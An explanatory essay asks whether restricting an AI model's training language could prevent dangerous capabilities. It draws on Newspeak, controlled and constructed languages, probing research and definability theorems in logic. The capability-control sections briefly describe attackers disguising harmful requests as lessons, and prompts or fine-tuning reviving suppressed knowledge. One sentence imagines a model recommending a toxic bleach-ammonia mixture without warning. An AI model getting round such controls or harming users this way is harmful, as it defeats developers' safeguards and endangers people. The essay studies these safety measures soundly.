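# Whether restricting an AI system's training language can restrict what it represents

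## What it would mean to limit a model by limiting its language

A language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text that its developers choose. Restricting its training language means choosing text written in a limited language, in the hope that the model will be unable to form, or at least to state, concepts for which that language has no words. If this worked, it would help with AI safety, because developers would not need to train the model to avoid dangerous acts it could not conceive of.

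The idea of limiting thought by limiting language predates AI. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a totalitarian Party is replacing English with Newspeak, a reduced form of English whose vocabulary shrinks every year. Syme, who works on the Newspeak dictionary, explains that thoughtcrime will become impossible "because there will be no words in which to express it". According to the novel's appendix, the compilers abolish some words, such as "justice" and "democracy", and remove unwanted senses from others. "Free" can still be used in "This dog is free from lice", but not to refer to political freedom. Someone who grew up speaking only Newspeak would not suspect that "free" once had a political sense, just as someone who had never heard of chess would not suspect that "queen" has a second meaning.

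The compilers of Newspeak also cut words simply to have fewer of them, which is a different policy. An online forum post, *Does newspeak actually decrease intellectual capacity?*, argues that removing the words for particular ideas may make those ideas harder to discuss, whereas shrinking the whole vocabulary would mostly lead speakers to build compounds and talk faster. An AI developer could likewise remove the vocabulary of one subject from the training data or train on a small general-purpose language.

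In Orwell's appendix, heretical thought was to become "literally unthinkable, at least so far as thought is dependent on words", a qualification that Syme leaves out. How far human thought depends on words is a long-standing question. The strong form of linguistic relativity holds that the language people speak determines what they can think, while the weak form holds only that it influences thought. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues, for instance, that language makes some abstract ideas, such as exact number, easier to represent and reason about.

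At first sight, a model seems a better subject for the experiment than a citizen. The Party had to wait until about 2050 for English to die out, while a developer can start with an untrained network and choose every word it will learn from. A model trained only on text also has no other source of information about the world, whereas a child raised on Newspeak would still see the empty shops and feel hungry.

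### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, pretraining, its one task is to predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". From these words the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: in their simplified example, 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The training program then looks up the token that really came next in the training text, or corpus, and computes the loss:

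loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is about 0.82 (in natural logarithms) if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network, to reduce the average loss.

The knowledge in a language model's weights is there because it helped with prediction, and nobody supplies definitions during training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn what kind of thing a dahlia is from a sentence that lists roses, dahlias and peonies before the word "flowers", and can learn some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2". The loss formula doesn't depend on whether a useful piece of knowledge has a name.

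Developers already do a lot to shape the text they train models on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, lists removing duplicates, harmful content and examples of dangerous knowledge among the aims of data curation. Some of this filtering targets individual words. For example, the makers of C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of English web text, dropped sentences containing offensive words from a blocklist. Restricting the training language would take this practice much further.

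New language can still reach a model after pretraining, through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of text, such as legal documents, and changes its weights. In in-context learning, a user puts information or examples into the prompt, which changes the network's internal activity but not its weights. A developer who has kept a word out of the corpus has no control over either route once other people can fine-tune or prompt the model.

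### How researchers look inside

The network turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. A representation is a pattern in these activations that tracks some feature of the world or the text and influences what the model does. It need not match any word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and notes that some concepts in a network may have no natural human description.

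The most common tool for finding a representation is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one feature from the activations. For example, to test whether a model distinguishes sentences about the past from sentences about the present, researchers run a few thousand labelled sentences through it and record the activations *h* at some layer. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the past and low for the present. If the score also sorts sentences not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information.

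They may contain it without the model using it, as Barez and colleagues stress, because activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. A very flexible probe can also succeed by exploiting noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. Another, amnesic probing, tests for use. Researchers delete the component of the activations that lies along the probe's direction,

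*h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w*,

and watch whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was relying on something in that direction, although an imprecise deletion can damage neighbouring information too.

Failure to find a concept in a model is harder to interpret than success. If a probe has low accuracy, the information may be missing, or the model may store it in a form too complicated for that probe. If behaviour doesn't change after a deletion, the network may only be holding a second copy. Researchers can therefore show that a concept has survived a restriction on language much more easily than they can show that it is absent, but a developer would want to certify its absence.

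### Capability control

The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines capability control as setting and enforcing hard limits on a model's behaviour so that nobody can elicit a forbidden capability, through ordinary use or deliberate attack. Alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, inherently depends on context. A request that is harmful from one person may be reasonable from a teacher, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as lessons. Capability control would rule out some things in every context, and the paper's example is detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

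Suppressing a capability is different from removing it. A suppressed capability is still in the model but isn't displayed, while a removed one would be gone. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly suppresses capabilities, and fine-tuning or a clever prompt can bring them back. Siddiqui and colleagues report that even methods designed to erase knowledge from a finished model may leave traces from which that knowledge later re-emerges. Restricting the training language aims to go further than suppression or removal, by preventing the capability from forming.

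Their paper sorts the methods into three layers: control of the training data, changes to the model's weights or representations, and guards around the deployed system. Restricted languages belong to the data layer, and a developer could build one with any of that layer's methods. With filtering, the developer would discard sentences that contain banned words. With curation, they would gather only texts that already use a small vocabulary. With synthetic data, they would have another model write the whole corpus in the chosen language or translate it into that language (one proposal names Sumerian).

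Controlling a model through its training data works only if the developer can find nearly all the text that gives rise to a capability. A program can find every occurrence of a banned word more easily than every passage that teaches a skill, but a search for "virus" can miss passages that teach virology without using the word. Missing some of the relevant text can matter in practice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls filtering the gold standard for removing capabilities when the data are fully labelled, but reports that a rival method removed them more effectively when half the labels were missing.

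### The chain of assumptions

For a restricted language to control a capability, a series of things has to follow one from another:

1. The developer removes certain words from the corpus.
2. So no sentence in the corpus states certain things.
3. So the corpus contains no evidence of those things.
4. So training produces no representation of them.
5. So the model cannot act on them.

Each "so" is a separate claim, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

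Removing a word from a language does not necessarily stop writers from expressing its meaning, because they can describe it in other words. Even Newspeak has "ungood" for "bad". A commenter on *Does newspeak actually decrease intellectual capacity?* notes that in Esperanto, an invented international language, the word for a hospital is made of parts meaning a building for people who are the opposite of healthy.

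Text can also contain evidence of something it never mentions, as when a bank statement reveals that someone took a holiday.

A model may represent a concept even when its training data contains no evidence for it, because it may build the concept from others that it has. Siddiqui and colleagues call this problem compositional generalization. Even after a developer has removed harmful knowledge, a large model might recover it by combining benign facts that remain in the model or that a user supplies in the prompt.

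A model might also do something it has no concept of. For example, a model with no concept of poison could still recommend cleaning a bath with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas, and it would have no reason to warn anyone.

A model trained on restricted language may lack a concept because it is too small or saw too little text, not because of the restriction. An experiment therefore needs a comparison model of the same size, trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

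### Deleting the words and deleting the evidence

Much of the confusion about restricted languages comes from treating two interventions, deleting the words and deleting the evidence, as one. Deleting the words removes the terms for a thing from the corpus but leaves the text whose patterns depend on that thing. Deleting the evidence removes that text, whether or not it names the thing. A developer can do either without the other. The table uses money as the example, and "money" there also stands for "cash", "pounds" and similar terms.

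| | Evidence of money left in | Evidence of money deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Word left in** | Ordinary text: "She had too little money, so she left the coat in the shop." | "Money" appears in an alphabetical word list, but nothing in the corpus involves prices, wages, debts or sales. |
| **Word deleted** | "The coat was 40 and she had 25, so she left it in the shop." | The corpus contains no buying, selling, earning or owing under any description. |

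The sentence about the coat at 40 has no word for what its numbers are amounts of, but a reader who works that out will be better at guessing how such sentences end, and so would a model. A quantity that affects the text but is never written in it is a latent variable. Removing the word "money" from a corpus while keeping the prices makes money a latent variable. In the opposite corner of the table, where the word remains but the prices are gone, a model could learn that "money" comes between "monetary" and "mongoose" but very little else.

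Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can recover a fact from this kind of indirect evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". The labels stood for five real cities. Every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and no single statement was enough to identify it. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, more often than a baseline built from mismatched questions. Performance on the study's harder tasks was unreliable.

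The result is only suggestive about restricted languages. GPT-3.5's pretraining data already included the word "Paris" and text about the city. The model inferred that a meaningless label stood for Paris, which is easier than forming a concept that its training data never named.

Orwell's Party tried to delete both words and the evidence of what they referred to. It cut down the dictionary, rewrote history, and planned to destroy Shakespeare, Milton and the rest of the old literature once it had versions in Newspeak. Search-and-replace is enough to delete the word "money" from a text, but deleting the evidence of money would also remove passages about shops, rents, burglaries and most of the marriages in Jane Austen's novels, along with much of the news. Dangerous subjects are entangled with useful ones in the same way. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that the virology behind vaccines also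 helps in making pathogens.

### Representation and expression

In a single sentence, Syme moves from what people can express to what they can think. Orwell is more careful in the appendix, where he allows that people can have thoughts they cannot put into words. Someone who knew only Newspeak could say that Big Brother is ungood but could not argue for it, and could hold ideas hostile to the Party only in "a vague wordless form".

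Researchers can examine separately whether a model represents a distinction and whether it expresses that distinction in output that someone else can read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises work in which probes recovered information from models' internal activity that went beyond their next-token predictions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives a clearer example, using five models that each carried a hidden concept. In some conditions, a probe identified the concept almost perfectly from the activations, while the part of the model that converts activity into tokens did not rank the corresponding word highly. The models had words for these concepts, but a model might also hold concepts that no human language has a word for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) starts from that possibility and proposes that people coin new words for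 such concepts.

The danger determines whether a developer needs to restrict what a model can express or what it can represent. If the worry is that the model will explain to someone how to culture a pathogen, it may be enough that the model cannot put the explanation into readable form. But a model that operates a computer by itself can carry out a harmful action without describing it, so removing its words for the action is not enough to prevent it.

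## Controlled and constructed languages and how their users extended them

People have used restricted languages for more than a century, and there is a good record of what they do when the permitted words can't express what they want to say. These languages include controlled languages, which are natural languages limited by rule to fewer words and constructions, and constructed languages, which are deliberately invented. Their history bears mainly on the first assumption in the chain, that removing words also removes the statements that used them.

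### Basic English

In 1930 Charles Kay Ogden, a linguist and philosopher at Cambridge, published a description of Basic English, a controlled language of 850 words. He intended it as an international second language and a first step toward full English. Orwell wrote broadcasts in it during the Second World War, and it later became one of his models for Newspeak. Ogden, though, wanted people to be able to say whatever they needed after as little study as possible.

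Ogden shortened his word list most by cutting verbs. Basic English has only 18, which he called operators, including "come", "get", "give", "go", "make", "put" and "take". Writers combine them with nouns and with words of direction such as "in" and "up". "Enter" becomes "go into", and "climb" becomes "go up". "Ask" becomes "put a question" when a person asks something and "make a request" when a person asks for something. "Question" and "request" are both on Ogden's list, so he removed the verb but kept its meaning in the two nouns.

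The figure of 850 also understates the vocabulary, since it counts only roots. Writers may add prefixes and endings to make words such as "unwise" and "prisoner", or join two words, as in "soapbox". Numbers, dates and measurements take their ordinary English forms. Ogden also assumed that learners would know roughly 200 international words, such as "radio".

The 850 core words of Basic English are enough to translate only part of the Lord's Prayer. "Forgive us our debts" becomes "make us free of our debts", which needs no extra vocabulary. "Hallowed be your name" becomes "may your name be kept holy", but "holy" is not on the core list, and neither is "heaven". Ogden had planned for such gaps. A student who needed Basic English for a particular field was to learn 100 more words for a broad area such as science, business or verse, and 50 for a speciality within it, bringing the total to 1,000.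 If a technical term was still missing, writers could put it in inverted commas and explain it in Basic words, with no limit on the number of terms they added this way.

Writers could still say what they wanted to with Basic English's small vocabulary, but they needed more words. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used Basic English in 1948 as an example of highly redundant language and noted that passages grow longer when someone translates them into it. Rudolf Flesch, an expert on readability, complained in *Harper's Magazine* in 1944 that the small vocabulary made texts awkward and harder to read than they needed to be.

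### Simplified Technical English

Simplified Technical English began in the 1980s, when European airlines asked the aerospace industry for maintenance documents that mechanics could follow even if English was not their first language. The January 2025 edition has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. The rules limit sentences to 20 words in instructions and 25 in descriptions, and forbid most complex verb forms.

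With few exceptions, each approved word has one meaning and one part of speech. "Test" is approved only as a noun, so a writer must use "do a test" instead of the verb "test". A writer may use "close" for closing a door or an electrical circuit, but not for closing a meeting, and must change "do not go close to the landing gear" to "do not go near the landing gear". Newspeak restricts "free" in much the same way. Aircraft manuals use these restrictions to prevent tired mechanics from misreading instructions.

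The dictionary does not contain "propeller", "grease", "aural warning system" or the verb "to drill", but writers may use them because separate rules allow whatever technical nouns and verbs the subject requires. Without those rules, the standard's maintainers would have to list every part of every aircraft and update the list whenever an engineer designed a new part.

The 900 words therefore restrict how people write but hardly restrict what they write about. By the end of 2024, 64 per cent of the previous edition's users came from outside aerospace and defence, from fields including medical devices and renewable energy. Some weapons programmes require their documents to be in Simplified Technical English. An AI training corpus made up of such documents would have a very small general vocabulary, but it would still contain all the specialised terms, which are the ones most likely to matter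 for safety.

### Toki Pona

Toki Pona, which the Canadian translator Sonja Lang published in 2001, is much smaller than either of these. It has about 130 words, and Lang kept it small to encourage simpler thinking. Its speakers express most things by combining these words. Alcohol is *telo nasa* ("strange water"), a friend is *jan pona* ("good person"), and a car is *tomo tawa* ("moving room").

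The meaning of these compounds depends heavily on context. In another conversation *tomo tawa* might mean a lift or a caravan, and a speaker who needs to distinguish them has to add a description. Toki Pona is therefore poorly suited to a parts catalogue, although a patient speaker can usually identify the right object. Speakers can refer to anything with a name, such as a particular place or person, by adapting the name to the sounds of the language and attaching it to a general noun. Canada, for example, is *ma Kanata*, "the land Kanata".

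The vocabulary has also grown. Lang's 2014 textbook taught about 120 words. Her 2021 dictionary, which drew on a survey of speakers, included 17 more, among them *misikeke* for medicine and *tonsi* for non-binary people. Speakers could already describe both concepts in compounds, and had chosen the language largely because it was so small, but they evidently wanted to mention them often enough to prefer a single word for each.

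### Loglan, a language built for an experiment

The constructed language Loglan began as an attempt to test whether language shapes thought, an idea known as linguistic relativity or the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis. James Cooke Brown, a sociologist at the University of Florida, started writing a short paper on how to test the hypothesis during the Christmas holidays of 1955. Brown, who was still working on the language more than thirty years later, recalled in the Loglan Institute's *Foreword* to the 1989 edition of his book on Loglan that he had meant to propose a tiny model language with a grammar taken from modern logic, which experimenters would teach to people of different nationalities in a laboratory.

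Brown wanted an invented language because natural languages come with cultures. If Hopi speakers and English speakers think differently about time, the cause may be their grammar or something else about their lives. In the Loglan Institute's *Introduction*, he compared a natural language to lightning, which a scientist would have to reduce to a manageable spark before studying it. Adults would learn a small invented language as a second language, and researchers would measure their thinking before and after.

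Whorf had argued that languages limit thought, so Brown proposed to remove some of those limits with Loglan, short for "logical language", and see whether thought expanded. He meant the effect to be large and recognisable. Instead of nouns, verbs and adjectives, Loglan has predicates with a fixed number of places, such as *madzo*, "X makes Y from Z". Its speakers can leave out tense. In English, "John and Bill painted the house" leaves open whether they did it together. A Loglan speaker has to choose between *e*, which makes separate statements about John and Bill, and *ze*, which treats them as a team. If Whorf was right, people who learned Loglan ought to become better at drawing inferences and noticing ambiguity.

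This is close to the reverse of restricting a model's language. A success for Loglan would have shown that extra linguistic equipment helps people think, not that people without the equipment are unable to have the thoughts. Brown separated the two claims himself in the Loglan Institute's *Testing the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis*. He called one containment, where a grammar's obligatory rules confine its speakers, and the other enablement, where a new notation makes new work possible. He thought that something absent could not restrict anyone. Roman arithmetic was slow by later standards because it lacked zero, but Brown denied that this lack had restricted the Romans. Elsewhere in the book he compared a language to a sign-painter's kit and remarked that a painter with no mauve cannot use mauve, which sounds much more like a restriction. His own example of zero counts against a strong version of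 that claim, because people in India and, separately, the Maya invented zero and must have done so without already having a sign for it.

#### Why nobody ran the experiment

Brown first tried to teach the language in 1957, when it had 400 words and about 100 rules. It was too small to learn, and he wrote that it seemed to rattle around in his subjects' heads like a pea in a shoebox, so he enlarged it. *Loglan* (Brown, 1960), published in *Scientific American* in June, presented the project to the public. It set out Whorf's claim alongside the view of other linguists and psychologists that all languages are, at least in principle, translatable into one another. The article drew a very large response and probably helped him win a grant from the US National Institutes of Health for 1961 and 1962. For much of the rest of the time, he paid for the work with royalties from Careers, a board game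 he had invented.

According to Brown's foreword for the Loglan Institute, the project came closest to a test in 1977. Readers of his 1975 books had begun to use Loglan and were finding defects in it. With the support of ten scholars, Brown asked the US National Science Foundation for money to repair the language and then run the experiment. The foundation refused, mainly, he believed, because the one linguist on the review panel disliked Loglan. He made the repairs anyway with volunteers, which took ten years.

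In 1977 and 1978 four apprentices came to learn Loglan from Brown in person, and within a month three of them could hold a conversation entirely in Loglan for 45 minutes a day. Then the repairs changed the language, nobody practised, and by 1989 these first speakers had largely lost the ability. Brown announced that year that Loglan was ready for the experiment, but admitted that there was nobody to teach it. Meanwhile, some of his followers had fallen out with him and built a rival version, Lojban, which led to a lawsuit.

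*The Role of Errors in the History of Loglans 2* (2015) states that nobody has ever performed or seriously attempted the test. Some informal trials did take place. *Quine and Loglan* (Molenaar, 2018), a thesis on the philosophy behind the language, mentions reports that learners used odder metaphors and noticed ambiguity more readily, but dismisses them as evidence because the learners were a small group of enthusiasts. Brown had seen similar things, including a fondness for invented words like "coolth", and conceded that Loglan might attract people who already talked that way. In 2017, the director of the Loglan Institute told Molenaar he guessed that perhaps no more than ten people were still involved.

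#### What the test would have needed

The experiment Brown eventually designed was far more demanding than his original short paper. It would have started with English-speaking students who knew no other language and were willing to be assigned one at random. Half of them, chosen at random, would take a test of verbal creativity, in which they might have to think of as many uses as they could for a brick after parachuting into the Amazon rainforest. The experimenters would then randomly divide all the students into four groups, to learn Loglan, Chinese, French or no new language, and test everyone at the end. Only half would take the first test because taking it might change their later answers, and comparing the two halves would show by how much.

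The groups had to reach the same level of competence, which meant studying for different lengths of time. If Chinese took four times as long as Loglan and French twice as long, the Chinese course might last eight months, the French course four and the Loglan course two. Brown predicted that Loglan would have the largest effect, Chinese a smaller one and French the smallest, and he regarded any other order as evidence against Whorf. If the prediction held, researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment in France and in China, making twelve groups, to rule out the possibility that the result was peculiar to North American students. Before any of this could start, the Institute needed fluent Loglan teachers.

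Even twelve groups would probably not have settled the matter. Molenaar describes the linguist Arnold Zwicky's 1969 objection that if the experimenters measured clear thinking by skill in the kind of logic built into Loglan, a good result would show only that practising logic makes people better at logic. *The Role of Errors in the History of Loglans 2* adds that modern logic was itself developed by speakers of European languages and shares the basic structure of those languages, so English speakers who learned Loglan would be getting more of what they already had. In *Sau La Lodtua*, a column in the Loglan newsletter, Holmes (1993) restated his earlier opinion that Loglan could express essentially nothing that English could not, and that a strong form of the hypothesis would therefore fail the test, but he then argued the other side.

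Using language models would remove several of Brown's practical difficulties. Researchers can train two initially identical networks on different corpora, with no first language to interfere, no volunteers to lose interest and no need for teachers. Zwicky's problem would remain, because researchers would still need a measure of thinking that does more than check how well each network has learned its own corpus.

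#### How Loglan grew

Loglan never yielded a result about linguistic relativity, but its users left good evidence of how people use a deliberately small language. Brown wanted Loglan to be small, with around 800 elementary predicates, but also able to express a very wide range of things, so he allowed speakers to make new words.

Loglanists added words by compounding and borrowing. For "suitcase", they started from *traci bakso*, "travel box", and shortened it to *racbao*. The 1975 rules forced borrowed words into a single pattern, which often made them unrecognisable. Brown later relaxed the rules to admit any form that a listener could not mistake for something else, which allowed *iglu*, *protoni* and *bakteriorodopsini* (a protein that some microbes use to capture light). His chapter on the subject, the Loglan Institute's *Words and Growth*, distinguishes seven kinds of vocabulary growth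 and has a section on importing the Latin names of species. After users started a journal in 1976, they proposed dozens of new words and expressions a year, and nearly all of them became part of the language.

In the Loglan Institute introduction, Brown argued that the freedom to make new meanings by combining old words is an essential property of human language that separates it from geometry or formal logic, where a new term needs a formal definition. If he had removed that freedom to keep Loglan small, he would no longer have had a language to experiment with. A developer who wants a language that cannot grow faces the same choice, and may end up with something more like a formal notation, in which it would be hard to write most of what people want to teach a model.

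### Making words under censorship

Ogden, Lang and Brown wanted their users to succeed in communicating, whereas censors want to prevent communication about certain subjects. Social media companies in China have long blocked or deleted posts containing particular words, usually because the government does not want people to discuss the subject. Users who wanted to discuss it anyway coined substitutes, and when the censors blocked those too, users coined new ones. *China Digital Times*, a news site based in California, has compiled a glossary of these terms.

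The blocking still made writing harder, and some readers must have missed the point. A substitute works only if readers can tell from the context what it stands for, which is much easier if they already know about the event. Chinese censors also remove reports and photographs, and a young person who has never seen any may not understand the substitute. Coining new words therefore works well when censors delete only the words for a thing, but much less well when they delete the evidence of it.

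### What the users already knew

In all of these cases, people found or made the words they needed. Ogden's Basic English and Simplified Technical English, the languages designed with the most concern for clarity, allowed for new terms from the start because their designers could not know what users would need to write about. Speakers of Lang's Toki Pona added words even though the language's appeal was its small vocabulary. Chinese social media users found ways to express what they meant despite determined opposition.

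But all these users already had the concepts. A translator who writes "make us free of our debts" knows what forgiveness is, and a mechanic has seen a propeller before opening the manual. Brown's experiment would have had the same limitation, because his subjects were to be adults with a full command of English. Modern Hebrew comes somewhat closer to the case of a learner with no other language. Brown mentions that its everyday use apparently spread from one family in Palestine who resolved to speak nothing else, and that the vocabulary, inherited from a sacred language, had to expand rapidly. Children in such families grew up with a language that lacked words for much of what was around them. However, they could see those things, and the adults coining the words knew other languages.

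The experience of these users helps predict how people would produce a restricted corpus, but it is weak evidence of what a model trained from scratch on that corpus would represent, because the model would have no other language to draw concepts from. The people producing the corpus would know a full language, as Ogden's translators did, and so would an AI system asked to translate modern texts into Sumerian. When the permitted vocabulary had no word for an idea, they would probably describe it, build a compound or borrow a term. The idea would then enter the corpus under another name, and a search for banned words would miss it.

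## When deleting a word deletes a meaning

Writers who can't use a word usually describe what it means, as the users of Basic English and Toki Pona did. Whether a description can fully replace the word depends on which other words remain. Logicians can answer this exactly for first-order logic, a simplified language. Its sentences combine words for properties and relations, such as "is a parent of", with "and", "not", "if", "every", "some" and "is the same as". A theory is a set of such sentences that speakers accept as true, and it supplies the background knowledge that connects the words.

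### Words that come back

Suppose an editor deletes "grandparent" from a language about families and keeps "parent". The background theory includes this sentence, in which *G* stands for "is a grandparent of" and *P* for "is a parent of":

G(x, y) ↔ ∃z (P(x, z) ∧ P(z, y))

A person x is a grandparent of y if and only if x is a parent of a parent of y. The editor can therefore replace "grandparent" with "parent of a parent" wherever it occurs, and anything that followed from the old text will still follow from the new one.

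A word that other words can replace in this way is explicitly definable. Ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, give the general form. An explicit definition of a word *R* in terms of a list of kept words τ, relative to a theory Σ, is a formula φ that uses only words from τ and for which

Σ ⊨ ∀x₁…xₙ (R(x₁, …, xₙ) ↔ φ(x₁, …, xₙ)).

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right is true in every situation where the theory is true. In first-order logic, this is equivalent to saying that the sentence can be proved from the theory. Deleting an explicitly definable word makes the text longer but removes none of its content.

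It can be hard to tell which deleted words can still be defined using the words that remain. Suppose the editor deletes every word for a direct ancestor or descendant except "great-grandparent" and "great-great-grandparent". These two words are still enough to define "great-great-great-grandparent". A person x is five generations above y exactly when x is a great-great-grandparent of some person u, all of whose great-grandparents are great-great-grandparents of y. Ten Cate and Comer set a version of this problem as an exercise.

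If x is five generations above y, then y's parent in that line of descent can serve as u. Conversely, if such a u exists, then one of x's children is a great-grandparent of u. By the description, that child is also a great-great-grandparent of y, so x is five generations above y. Few editors would spot this in advance.

### Words that do not

Now suppose the editor deletes "parent" and keeps "grandparent". Compare two families with the same four members, ignoring everyone else:

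| | Who is a parent of whom | Who is a grandparent of whom |
|---|---|---|
| First family | a of b, a of c, b of d | a of d |
| Second family | a of b, a of c, c of d | a of d |

The remaining language can describe only who is a grandparent of whom, and that is the same in both families. Any phrase in this language is therefore true of b and d in both families or in neither. But b is a parent of d only in the first family, so no phrase, however long, can mean "parent".

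Padoa's method, which the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described in 1900, is a way to show that a word cannot be defined from certain other words. It involves finding two situations that fit the background theory and agree on everything the other words describe, but differ on the word in question.

Some information about parenthood survives the deletion. Since nobody is their own parent, a family with a grandparent and grandchild must include at least one other person. The remaining language can state that fact, but not which of the others links the two.

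### Beth's theorem

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that, in first-order logic, if the other words determine a word's meaning, they can also define it. So either a definition or two situations of Padoa's kind must exist, even if someone has looked for both and found neither.

His theorem uses a second notion, implicit definability. A theory Σ implicitly defines *R* in terms of the kept words τ if, for all situations A and B that have the same members and make Σ true,

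if Sᴬ = Sᴮ for every S in τ, then Rᴬ = Rᴮ.

Here Rᴬ is the set of things, or pairs of things, to which *R* applies in situation A. Padoa's method is to find a counterexample to this condition. By Beth's theorem, a first-order theory implicitly defines a word if and only if it explicitly defines that word. So whenever a word has no explicit definition in the theory, some pair of situations proves that it has none.

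One direction is easy, because a definition in the kept words must pick out the same things whenever those words do. For the other direction, ten Cate and Comer use a result called Craig's interpolation theorem: if one formula implies another, there is a formula between them that uses only the words they share. The first formula implies the one in between, which implies the second. The proof then goes as follows:

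1. Make a second copy of the theory and put a mark on every word in it, so that *R* becomes *R′*.
2. Implicit definability now means that if both copies are true and the kept words agree with their marked versions, then whatever is *R* is also *R′*.
3. Rearrange this into an implication with the unmarked theory and *R* on the left, and the marked theory, the agreement condition and *R′* on the right.
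4. The two sides share only the kept words, so Craig's theorem supplies a formula in those words that lies between them. That formula is the definition.

The definition may be too long to use. Ten Cate and Comer report that no computable function of the lengths of two formulas limits how long the formula between them may have to be. The theorem also fails if the situations must be finite, as real families are. For example, in a family tree where everyone has two children except the last generation, who have none, the words "parent" and "descendant" determine whether the number of generations is even. No first-order formula in those words expresses this, although an English sentence can by using the word "even".

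Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, regards it as open to debate what such theorems tell us about natural language. English can also do something that first-order logic cannot, which is to talk about relations in general. Someone without the word "parent" could still say that there is some relation which, taken twice, makes a person a grandparent:

∃P ∀x ∀y (G(x, y) ↔ ∃z (P(x, z) ∧ P(z, y)))

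This is a Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who used it for scientific theories. Van Benthem explains that scientists can seldom define theoretical terms explicitly using only what they observe. A Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that…" and still describes the observable situations in which the theory works. The one for "parent" cannot distinguish the two families, but it describes the role that parenthood plays, and a speaker could invent a name for whatever plays that role. Similarly, if the word "electron" were deleted from physics, writers could still say that some things behave as electrons do.

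### The cost of a small vocabulary

If short words can be replaced by phrases, it is natural to ask how much longer a text has to be. A vocabulary of V words gives Vⁿ different strings of n words. With 850 words, there are at most 850¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁹, ten-word strings. To match that number with 130 words, a writer needs strings of length

n = 10 × log 850 / log 130 ≈ 13.9,

which means 14 words. With only 65 words, 17 would be enough. Cutting the vocabulary by more than nine-tenths therefore adds only seven words to a ten-word string.

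These figures are the best case, because most strings of words are nonsense and people do not choose their words to convey as much information as possible. More importantly, a language can have enough strings and still lack the right meanings. For example, the language with "grandparent" but not "parent" has infinitely many sentences, but none of them means that b is a parent of d.

### Semantic primes

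The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard believe that about 65 basic meanings, which they call semantic primes, are enough to paraphrase any word in any language. They include "someone", "do", "happen", "because", "good", "bad", "want" and "die".

Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, argues that if people can explain complicated words using simpler ones without going in circles, they must eventually reach words that nothing simpler explains. He paraphrases feeling envious as feeling something bad because one thinks that something good happened to someone else and not to oneself, that this is bad, and that one wants such things to happen to oneself. In his paraphrase of "X broke Y", X does something to Y, something happens to Y because of this, and afterwards Y is no longer one thing. His full version uses 27 words to replace three, whereas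 under the counting argument even a writer who exchanged a vocabulary of 30,000 words for one of 65 would need a text only about two and a half times as long.

Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, recalls that she proposed 14 primes in 1972 and that the list grew to 65 in 2014, when she and Goddard concluded that it was complete. But Goddard concedes that nobody can prove absolutely that a meaning is indefinable, only that every attempt to define it has failed. Padoa's method can prove indefinability, but only relative to a theory that someone has written down, and nobody has written one for the whole of English.

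People who write these paraphrases often use more than the primes. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) explains that writers may include other words, called semantic molecules, to keep a paraphrase from becoming too long. Experts sometimes spend weeks or months paraphrasing a single word. Minimal English, a practical language that uses the primes, also allows new words. Griffith University's *The Vocabulary of Minimal English* suggests that a version for the Pacific could add "kava" and one for the Arctic could add "seal".

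#### Objections to the primes

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the primes exist in every language. In a review of a collection of studies, published in the journal *Language*, van Driem (2004) pointed out that Nepali has no word or expression with the same meaning as the English "feel". Supporters can answer that a prime needs to match only one sense of a word, and that several words may express the same prime in different contexts. Van Driem objected that with so much freedom, the search for universal meanings could hardly fail.

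Linguists have a similar dispute about Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, which some say has no word for "part". Wierzbicka replies that Warlpiri speakers can say that our bodies have many "things", some of them inside. In the Warlpiri translation of Saint Paul's remark that a body has many parts, the body has a head, two arms, two legs and many others. Whichever side is right about the prime, Warlpiri speakers can evidently talk about parts of the body.

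These objections matter little to a developer who wants to restrict English, because the primes only need to work in English. Riemer (2006), in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, raises a more relevant problem. He imagines a Georgian chemist who wants to tell him what the Georgian word for water means. They share almost no language, so she writes "H₂O", and he understands at once. He already knows the formula, though it is no simpler than the word "water". Riemer concludes that a definition works by drawing on what the listener already knows, not by being simple.

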